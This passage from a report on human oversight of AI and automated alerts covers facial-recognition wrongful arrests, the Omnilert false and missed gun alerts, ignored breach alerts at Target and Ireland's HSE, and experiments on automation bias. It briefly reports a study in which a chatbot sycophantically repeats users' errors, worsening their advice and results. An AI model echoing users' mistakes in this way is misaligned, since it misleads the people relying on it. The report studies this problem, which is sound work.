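The Israeli military denied this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a longer statement that June, it repeated that its analysts, not its software, make these decisions.

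The military is partly describing what its rules require, while the officers are describing what they say happened in practice. A rule requiring independent examination is compatible with widespread 20-second approvals. But the 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, not an average, and it may leave out work that colleagues did before or after. The military has not published records of how long analysts spent on each name, which files they opened and how many names they rejected, which would settle much of the dispute.

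### What an inquiry can show about cause

Inquiries are good at establishing a sequence of events when machines have kept records. Investigators could prove that the *Vincennes* had correct altitude data, regardless of what the crew remembered. Inquiries can also show that people knew about a fault before an accident, as with Patriot's identification system.

Investigators have trouble determining which failure mattered most. At Minab, a corrected database entry, a working link to the analyst's note or a look at a recent picture might each have prevented the strike. All of these omissions can count as causes, but a single accident is not enough to calculate how many future deaths each repair would prevent. For example, the officials' mention of staff cuts establishes that a safeguard was missing, but not how often it had worked when in place.

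The choice of investigators also affects what they find. Ding notes that serving operators usually staff military boards of inquiry and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page official *Vincennes* report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never names RCA, which built Aegis. Someone who read only this report would naturally conclude that the captain and crew alone caused the accident.

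The Army's inquiry into a different attack was similarly limited. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it, no alarm sounded, and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear after hearing an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the Army concluded it had made every effort to prevent casualties, although some soldiers' sworn statements described shortcomings in the port's security. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reports that a US official told the Associated Press the inquiry was meant to establish facts and circumstances, not wrongdoing. The lack of disciplinary recommendations is therefore weak evidence that commanders managed the risk well.

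Hindsight biases even independent investigators. Once they know that a building was a school, the analyst's note from 2019 looks like an obvious warning, though before the strike it may have been one of thousands of notes about small changes at military sites. Evidence collected before an accident is less affected by hindsight. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the testing of Aegis three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown, but its staff had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988. They found that crews could often guess the direction and timing of a test attack, which would have made the system and its operators look better than they were.

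Accident reports are also a biased sample, because inquiries follow disasters. Nobody investigates the crew that rejected a wrong classification and let a friendly aircraft pass, so the reports can't show how often human oversight succeeds. Records of near misses would give a better idea. For example, a record of every time a Patriot locked on to a friendly aircraft before 2003, and of what its crew did next, could have shown how often operators caught the error.

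The same comparison would make the Minab inquiry far more informative. Suppose 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and one of these was a school. Commanders who bypassed all 300 warnings would have seen no civilian disaster in 299 cases, and would have had little reason to expect one at Minab in particular. If only three targets carried a warning, ignoring it would look much more reckless, and rechecking those three sites would have taken very little effort. The Pentagon could publish the number of targets with warnings without identifying the other targets.

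## Investigations of wrongful arrests, school alarms and network breaches

Time pressure helps explain several of the military accidents, but not the arrest of Robert Williams. Someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018, and police had 15 months to investigate before they handcuffed Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020. He had nothing to do with the theft. The case is unusually well documented because his lawsuit forced the police to hand over internal documents.

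### From a poor picture to an arrest in Detroit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented Williams, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his account of what happened.

1. A security camera filmed the thief. The picture was poor, and a cap shaded his face.
2. In March 2019, Michigan State Police ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent Detroit an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The accompanying sheet warned that this was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.
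3. A Detroit detective put the licence photograph in a line-up of six. He showed it to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams.
4. The detective used the match and her choice to obtain an arrest warrant. According to the complaint, the magistrate did not receive all the relevant information.
5. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. When he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, the officers could see that it showed someone else.

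Before step 4, the detective could have asked Williams where he had been. Williams later worked out that he had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car. The detective could also have compared the footage with Williams's current appearance, as officers did after the arrest.

The line-up was not an independent check, because the software's wrong matches are usually lookalikes and a witness who picks one is repeating the software's mistake. The contractor could add even less, because she had only seen the footage that the search picture came from. The ACLU (2024) notes that other known wrongful arrests in Detroit followed the same pattern of a poor picture, a match and a line-up.

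Detroit police said officers had only general policies on technology, identification and arrests to guide them at the time, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The department later wrote a facial recognition policy that requires three people to sign off on a match and allows officers to use it only as a tip.

The new policy did not stop police from arresting Porcha Woodruff for carjacking on a faulty match in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Metro Times reports that police also arrested Michael Oliver on a faulty match under the newer rules, but he was in custody months before Williams was. In Woodruff's case, the victim had picked her photograph from a line-up, so officers could believe that they had used the match only as a tip. The three signatures presumably confirmed that the two faces looked alike, which was true but was weak evidence that she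 was the carjacker.

Williams's settlement deals with this problem more directly. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They may hold a line-up only if other reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also requires training, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years. Fortune (2024) reports that the police must review their cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence. These rules should work better than asking detectives to compare faces more carefully, because they would block the arrest even if everyone involved found the match convincing.

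### The Washington Post's review, and cases since

The problem extended beyond Detroit. For *Arrested by AI* (2025), Washington Post reporters examined records from 23 police departments that kept enough detail on their use of facial recognition. Fifteen had arrested people identified by the software, despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that some officers treated the software's suggestions as facts.

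The review also covered the eight wrongful arrests then known in the United States. Seven of those arrested were black. Police had relied on problematic witness statements in six of the cases, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025). In one, from the St Louis area, the witness was a security guard who had suffered a brain injury in the attack under investigation. He picked Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than 16 months in jail.

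The eight cases are a minimum. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* points out that two of them were unknown until the Post found them. Many defendants never learn that software first suggested their name. One of Williams's lawyers told Fortune that people charged on a match and a line-up are often pressured to plead guilty, which would hide a mistake permanently. There is no count of how many searches led to a correct arrest, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the eight cases. The review is stronger evidence of how detectives work than of how often they arrest the wrong person.

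In its summary in *Arrested by AI*, an Online News Association page about a journalism prize, the newspaper says there has been no scientific testing of how reliable these tools are. Laboratories regularly test the algorithms, so the claim is too strong if it refers to them. It is closer to the truth if it refers to the whole process, which starts with a poor picture, continues with a detective's choice and ends with a line-up.

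Later cases look similar. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) for indecent exposure after a facial recognition search and a line-up. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone placed him about 12 miles away. In a case that came to light in March 2026, police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to identify a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, as a suspect in a bank fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time.

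In both cases the evidence that cleared the suspect already existed when police made the arrest. Obtaining phone or bank records takes a detective some hours of work and perhaps a court order, so a heavy caseload could well explain why nobody obtained them. But the published accounts don't include these detectives' caseloads, and better staffing would not help a detective who thinks the line-up has already identified the culprit.

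### The snack bag at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, bought a camera system called Omnilert in 2023 to look for guns in its schools. It cost $2.66 million, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). On the evening of 20 October 2025, the system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting to be picked up outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos. Police with guns drawn ordered him and three friends to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them.

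Reviewers had already rejected the alert. The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The first and fifth rows below come from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at an image and approved the alert |
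| 7:04 | The alert went to school and police personnel |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a county police sergeant reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatched officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

The county's designated reviewers did their job by cancelling the alert within two minutes, and the failure came afterwards. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner. The principal opened the link in her text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed it only after speaking to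 police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

The students tell the last part differently. Their lawyer told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*) that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which implies that she knew about it. No court has ruled on this. The inspector general's version seems more likely, because a principal who knew that the county's head of school safety had dismissed the alert would have had little reason to call the police. Even so, she had looked at the picture herself and was apparently unsure. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports, citing Ars Technica, that she acknowledged in her message to the school officer that the object might not be a weapon.

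Under county policy, principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes" and do not decide how to respond. It is hard to leave that decision to others after receiving a picture of a possible gunman at your own school. The principal also had little practice with alerts. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day, which would be about one every two weeks at each of its roughly 175 schools. The central reviewers see several a day and know that nearly all are false.

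Because the alert went to so many people, each of them could restart a response that the reviewers had stopped. Suppose each of 15 recipients mistakenly calls the police about only one cancelled alert in 10,000. At 12 false alerts a day, armed officers would still respond to a cancelled alert about once every eight weeks. With three recipients, this would happen about once every nine months. The real rate is probably lower, since only one such response is known from thousands of alerts, but the calculation supports the inspector general's recommendation that the county reconsider how many people it notifies. However, if the county notifies fewer people, a principal might not get the alert in a real shooting and so couldn't lock the doors.

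Training was the inspector general's other main concern. Investigators heard that administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but the county produced no attendance logs to confirm it. UA.News says that the principal had no training on Omnilert. The inspector general recommended training sessions twice a year for executive staff and police, and recommended that everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that they all see alerts in the same format. Switching to the app is probably the more useful change, because even a trained principal can miss a text message while enlarging a photograph, but would be unlikely to miss a cancellation stamped across it.

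The police might also have stopped the response. One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant, and nine other police personnel had received it, so the department already had the correct assessment when the precinct sent its cars. But the school's officer phoned the precinct, where apparently nobody checked whether the alert was still open, though a dispatcher's call to the school safety office would have taken less than a minute. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the school system loses control of the notifications once the police are involved. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns.

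### What counts as a false alarm in a school

Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent agreed, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. That claim is defensible for the software, which is meant to send people anything that could be a gun, but harder to defend for the whole service, because the company's own staff had looked at the image and approved it. According to the lawsuit, the alert had a 90% confidence rating.

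The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the county's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. A principal who sees a 90% rating may think a gun is nearly certain when the record suggests that one is very unlikely. The students' side describes the other 99% of alerts as false. That may slightly overstate the software's errors, since a correct alert about a police officer's own pistol would not require a call either, but the difference hardly matters to the person deciding whether to send armed officers.

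The inspector general's investigation found no racial bias in the alert and attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not the bag. Allen's grandfather disagrees and also doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding covers only the alert, not the principal's decision to call. Software that ignores race can still put some students in more danger if the people who see the picture respond differently depending on the student's race.

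Weeks later, in November 2025, police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after another Omnilert alert and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The county retrained its administrators and police partners that month, but the report does not make clear who approved this alert, so the incident is weak evidence of whether the retraining helped.

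The human reviewers failed at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, which uses ZeroEyes, a rival system whose analysts confirm each detection before notifying anyone. According to Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the analysts apparently confirmed a clarinet as a weapon, and the school went into lockdown. The principal asked parents to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon. ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy, so it is impossible to say whether this mistake was rare or typical.

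In November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials. They want a court to stop the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

### The gun that the cameras missed at Antioch

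Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same company's system missed a real gun, raising no alert before a school shooting. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that the district had signed a two-year, $1 million contract for Omnilert in 2023.

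The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras, whereas Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to them, Musa reported for CNN. If the gun was in view but too small for the software to recognise, better software or a sharper camera might have caught it, but if it was never in view, no alert threshold would have made any difference.

The company has since blamed the district's choice of where to install the technology, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The company also points out that the same camera later flagged police officers' guns. This shows that the camera was working, but a weapon an officer has drawn in the open is easier to detect than a pistol a student hides until the last moment. A wounded student has sued the company, NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports,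 and the court may establish more about what the camera recorded.

Antioch is clearly a false negative, but it is less clear that an operator made an omission error, because there is no evidence that the software led anyone to watch the cafeteria less closely. The school also had a police officer, controlled entrances and safety drills. A district spokesman said that no single system would keep people safe, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). To find out whether the cameras had made staff less watchful, investigators would have to compare what staff did before and after 2023, and none seems to have done so.

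Nashville has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added another gun detection system in its middle and high schools. This should close some blind spots, but it will also produce more false alerts, and the district will need people to review them.

### Correct alerts at Target and in Ireland's health service

The best-known cases of people not acting on correct software alerts are network breaches. In both cases below, the alerts came from conventional security products, before analysts had today's AI tools.

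In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the breach in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), mostly from testimony and press reports. Target had recently bought malware detection software from FireEye for $1.6 million. The software raised alerts on 30 November, as the thieves installed tools for taking the data out, and again on 2 December, when the data began to leave. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the first warning to the security operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. Target removed the malware on 15 December, three days after the US Department of Justice told it about the theft.

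Target said its staff had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. That decision may have been reasonable for a single alert, because the software reportedly gave the malware a generic label and a large retailer sees many such alerts. It is harder to excuse after the second set of warnings, especially as Target's antivirus software had also flagged suspicious activity on the same server.

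The Senate staff did not attribute the failure to understaffing. Target had analysts on duty around the clock and, according to press reports at the time, more than 300 information security staff. The FireEye software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. This can be sensible with a new product, which might delete something the tills need, but each alert then depends on a person with the time and authority to respond.

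Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), had far fewer people. The consultancy PwC investigated the May 2021 ransomware attack for the HSE's board in *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. On 31 March, the antivirus software on the employee's computer detected two tools that intruders commonly use, but it was set only to monitor, not to block them. On 13 May, the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Early the next morning, the attackers encrypted the HSE's computers. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled appointments.

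PwC found that the HSE had about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff for more than 70,000 devices, or about 4,700 devices per person. It also found that these staff lacked the expertise to do what the HSE expected of them, and that no senior executive was responsible for cybersecurity. Restarting the servers suggests that the team read the warning but did not understand it, so a larger team with the same skills might have done the same.

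The same attackers got into the network of Ireland's Department of Health, but people there investigated the suspicious activity on 13 May, and security tools stopped the ransomware when it ran the next morning. This shows that a correct alert was still worth acting on a day before the damage, although the HSE is much larger than the department and might not have contained the attack as easily.

Baltimore County's schools also suffered a ransomware attack, in November 2020. The state had warned the county several times in earlier years that its servers were poorly protected, according to Center Maryland's *Baltimore County schools partially at fault for 2020 cyberattack* (2023). The finding comes from the *Investigative Report Summary* (2023) of the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education, which later investigated Kenwood. Managers received these warnings from auditors and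 had years to respond, so neither alert fatigue nor a busy shift can explain the delay.

There appears to be no comparable public inquiry yet into a breach where AI had sorted the alerts first. Such an inquiry would have to establish whether the AI showed an analyst the crucial alert. If the AI closed the alert or moved it to the bottom of the queue, the analyst did not ignore a correct alert, and the employer would need to change the AI's settings or audit the alerts it closes.

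### Why an ignored alert needs a different remedy

| Case | The software | The people | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Detroit | Suggested the wrong man | Arrested him without independent evidence | Commission error |
| Lawton Chiles, Florida | Flagged a clarinet | Analysts approved the alert | Commission error |
| Kenwood | Flagged a student with a snack bag | Reviewers cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation and reported it | Commission error |
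| Antioch | Raised no alert | Had no warning to act on | False negative, and possibly an omission error |
| Target | Flagged the malware | Decided that it could wait | Ignored correct alert |
| HSE | Flagged the intruders' tools | Did not open an investigation | Ignored correct alert |

Detroit and Kenwood needed an obstacle between the alert and the armed response, such as a rule requiring independent evidence or a call to the safety office. Target and the HSE already had too many obstacles to acting on alerts. Requiring two signatures protects people from wrongful arrest, but it would cause a security operations centre to miss more intrusions. Suppose two analysts, judging independently, each dismiss 30% of correct alerts. If both must agree before anyone acts, the team will ignore 51% of them. If either can start an investigation, the team will ignore 9%.

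Training staff to distrust software has the same drawback. It could have helped the Detroit detective, but Target's analysts had already discounted a correct warning. More cameras or sensors might help at Antioch, where nothing detected the gun, but not at the HSE, where staff needed to understand the warnings they had.

Target and the HSE had no default action for serious alerts that nobody had resolved. The software could isolate the affected computer until an analyst clears it, which usually does little harm when the alert is false. A hospital would need exceptions, because the isolated computer might be controlling a scanner with a patient inside. For those machines, a named person would have to respond within a fixed time, and the organisation would need enough trained staff to cover nights. The HSE had 15 people and no executive in charge, so it could not have guaranteed such a response.

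## Trials of training and interface design

An employer can try to improve operators' judgement by training them or by changing what their screens show. Researchers have tested many versions of both, mostly on students and paid volunteers. A useful trial measures how people respond to both correct and incorrect output, because general distrust of the machine leads operators to dismiss real threats.

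### Practising with a machine that fails

Psychologists in Berlin tested whether people need to see a diagnostic aid fail or only hear that it can. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper ran the first experiment in 2006. Some participants received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training, while others only heard that this might happen. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that people who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking while the aid reported no fault.

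The 2008 experiment used the opposite kind of failure. In it, 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, though the researchers excluded one of them. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the software could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, it also missed two of the ten faults during an hour of practice. In the 100-minute test that followed, the software missed two faults and later misdiagnosed one.

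| Event in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The groups were tiny, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 62 percentage points, but the gap at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance. The warned students had caught up by the second missed fault, presumably because the first eventually became obvious and they learned the same lesson from it. Security staff seldom get that lesson at work, so they may be able to learn it only in training.

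Training in which students saw the automation miss faults did not reduce commission errors, where they followed its wrong diagnosis. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at about half of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who recognized it was wrong. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so telling them to check more would not have helped.

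Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they saw fail. Practice with one kind of error may not carry over to the other, so a checkpoint would need to train screeners on both bombs without a red frame and harmless objects with one.

The training took about an hour. Afterwards, students who had seen the software miss faults requested about a third more information while it reported no fault. A screener who already looks at every bag could do the same by searching unflagged bags more carefully. In the invented example, 989,906 items a day raise no alert, which is too many for anyone to search more carefully. Live facial recognition officers never see the unflagged faces, so they would benefit only from practice with wrong matches. The test began straight after the training, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

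Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures influence people more strongly than a run of correct results. Correct results may still matter. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues first showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions, to establish the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. No group saw early failures, so the study can't show how much the correct early suggestions contributed. Still, a police force that introduces software by demonstrating its successes gives its officers a similar introduction.

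*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice and training do not prevent complacency or automation bias. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since almost a fifth of the trained students still overlooked each fault the automation missed.

### Warnings and short lessons about AI

Warning people takes much less time than putting them through an hour of simulated failures. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a medical theme. The participants were students and online volunteers, not clinicians. They sorted fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI system made 60 recommendations, ten of them wrong, all on the same kind of sample. The table gives error rates on those samples while the AI was on.

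| Participants | Warning | Errors with the warning | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 198 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 243 | The same general warning | 32% | 35% |

The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that worked without AI. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. The unaided group made errors on only 4% of the same samples, far fewer than even the people who used the AI after reading the warning. The type of mistake the AI made, false positive or false negative, had no clear effect in either experiment.

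Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was 80% correct made errors on 20% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for those who read that it was 20% wrong. That difference was not statistically significant, and earlier work they cite found no difference between the two wordings. The change is easy enough to be worth making, but its benefit is likely to be small. Participants who received no figure guessed the AI's error rate more accurately than the other groups but still followed its wrong advice most often, so knowing roughly how often software fails may not help people recognize when it is wrong.

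The warnings in the first experiment did not make people reject more correct advice, but the task was so easy that a suspicious participant could look again and see the right answer. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) used harder tasks, in which 131 people classified geometric shapes by rules they had to learn or separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. Everyone heard that the AI made some errors. Half also heard that they should remain cautious and that their intuition was a useful guide to its mistakes.

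The cautious group, whose instruction took only seconds to read, accepted 44% of wrong advice, against 46% in the other group, and 85% of correct advice, against 86%. A more sensitive analysis found that caution slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice and had no clear effect on the harm from wrong advice.

Lessons on how AI works have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Nineteen students had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, which took about 3.4 minutes longer to read than the control group's text. They accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also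 rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

Over the eight puzzles, the average reader of the longer text accepted 0.3 fewer wrong answers and rejected 0.7 more correct ones. The experiment is small, but the longer text seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better judges. Students who took longer to decide also accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, so extra time did not clearly improve their judgement either.

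Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so short lessons can work. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, which is a broader skill than rejecting a wrong alert.

A user's own mistakes can affect the advice a chat assistant gives. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that when users' errors spread into a chatbot's answers, both the advice and the users' final performance got worse. Teaching users about AI and prompt writing made the chatbot repeat their wrong answers less often but did not stop the errors from spreading. An analyst who asks an assistant to confirm that a login is harmless might therefore get agreement where a neutral question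 would have produced a warning. A prompt template with a built-in request for evidence on both sides could help, because analysts would not have to remember to ask for it on a night shift.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Interface designers can make the operator commit to a judgement before the AI's answer appears. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

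The best-known test of forcing functions is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In an experiment with 199 participants, forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. However, participants rated the forcing designs less favourably, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Employers can't count on having a team of such people, and tired staff may not want to do extra thinking, whatever their personality.

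Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people who enjoy thinking least. This task is closer to security work than most, because it involves judging from ambiguous evidence whether someone is dangerous. If a person's first judgement is little better than a guess, recording it gives them no strong reason to reject the AI's recommendation.

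People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still switch to a wrong one, as some West Point cadets and members of the public did when identifying aircraft. In a medical study of X-ray interpretation, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants gave their own reading before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, and by 3.4 points overall on images that showed disease. The study did not test showing the AI's answer from the start, so the losses might have been worse without the first reading.

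The procedure fits some security jobs better than others. An X-ray screener could judge each bag before the red frames appear, though a first judgement that takes eight of the 15 seconds leaves only seven to consider the frames. An analyst could judge an employee-reported email before seeing the AI's verdict. But an officer using live facial recognition sees only pairs of faces that the software has already matched, so hiding the similarity score would not hide the fact that the software had found a match.

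A force could get round this by mixing in pairs that the software considers different people, so that being shown a pair no longer implies a match. In the busiest Romford trial, one half-minute decoy for each of the 16 alerts would have taken eight minutes, which is easy to fit in except during a burst of alerts. The network team in the invented example would not have time for this, because one decoy per alert would cut its time for each from 3.6 minutes to 1.8. Forcing functions are most likely to stay in use in jobs with few alerts and serious consequences. Managers would also have to stop staff from clicking any answer just to reveal the AI's.

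### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Seeing the machine's reasons might help an operator spot a bad one, but a written reason can sound convincing without giving the operator any new way to test it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their account, people check an AI's answer if checking takes less effort than solving the problem themselves and seems worth the trouble. According to *AI Watchdog*, across their five studies, with 731 participants in all, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier than doing the task unaided.

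The two results are compatible if most explanations don't make checking much easier. This also fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias increases when verification is hard. Suppose software flags a login as suspicious. If the explanation is "Unusual behaviour for this user", the analyst still has to do the whole investigation. If it is "First login from this country; the user's phone logged in from the London office four minutes earlier", with links to both records, the analyst has two facts to check, which takes perhaps a minute. A false explanation this specific would also be easier to catch, provided the analyst opens the records.

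Adding detail alone does not have this effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces that break an AI's advice down by the type of data behind it. The AI was right 75% of the time. The added detail changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. Across all conditions, people overrode 28% of the correct advice and only 39% of the wrong advice. Their overrides replaced correct answers with wrong ones in 20.8% of trials and could have corrected wrong answers in at most 9.7%, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

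That comparison is a reason not to judge an interface by how often people override it. Operators may still be right to override it, depending on which mistakes matter most. For example, a police force could reasonably accept several missed matches to avoid one wrongful arrest.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of questions and volunteers on 76%. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the volunteers. Highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect on over-reliance. Expertise may therefore give less protection when a wrong answer comes with a fluent argument.

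Designers have also tried showing only part of an explanation, to make the user complete the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. Hiding part of a solution wastes the operator's time when the complete solution is quick to check.

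Vicente and Matute cite a recent meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An employer whose staff have only seconds per case should therefore time them with and without a proposed explanation. A 20-second explanation helps an understaffed team if it replaces five minutes of searching through logs, but if staff have to search the logs anyway, it adds 20 seconds to every alert, or 56 hours a day in the invented example.

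### Confidence scores and graded alarms

A confidence score shows the operator the software's estimate of how likely a particular alert is to be real. It helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten alerts with a 90% score are real. Very few alerts in Baltimore County had needed the police, so a principal who believed the 90% rating reported for the snack-bag alert would have been worse off than one who saw no number.

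*Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) describes another risk, anchoring. When software that tries to detect AI-written essays reports "AI content: 87%", the figure can influence a teacher's judgement before the teacher has studied the essay. The study compares a 7% score with an 87% score to measure this effect. An officer who sees a similarity score before comparing two faces could be influenced in the same way.

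Graded alarms sort alerts into levels instead of giving each a precise number. They appeal to an understaffed team mainly because they save time. In the invented example, the software could mark every alert that would have passed the stricter threshold as urgent and the rest as routine.

| | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 1,081 | 9,013 |
| Real threats among them | 81 | 14 |
| Share that are real | 1 in 13 | 1 in 644 |
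| Hours needed to check them all | 180 | 1,502 |

A team of 100 could check every urgent alert and use its remaining 420 hours to check about a quarter of the routine ones, chosen at random. It would find about 85 threats a day, compared with 34 when it chose all its alerts at random. A team of 50 would find about 82 instead of 17. These figures assume that full checks are always accurate and that the software's scores follow the bell curves described earlier.

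Nearly all of this gain comes from checking the best leads first, and operators need not get better at judging individual alerts. Staff would probably learn to ignore routine alerts, and an intruder who knew how the software graded alerts could try to trigger only routine ones. Checking a random sample of routine alerts every day would limit both problems. Before relying on the grades, an employer should compare them with the results of past investigations, because real scores may separate threats from harmless items much less cleanly.

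### Losing the skill to work without AI

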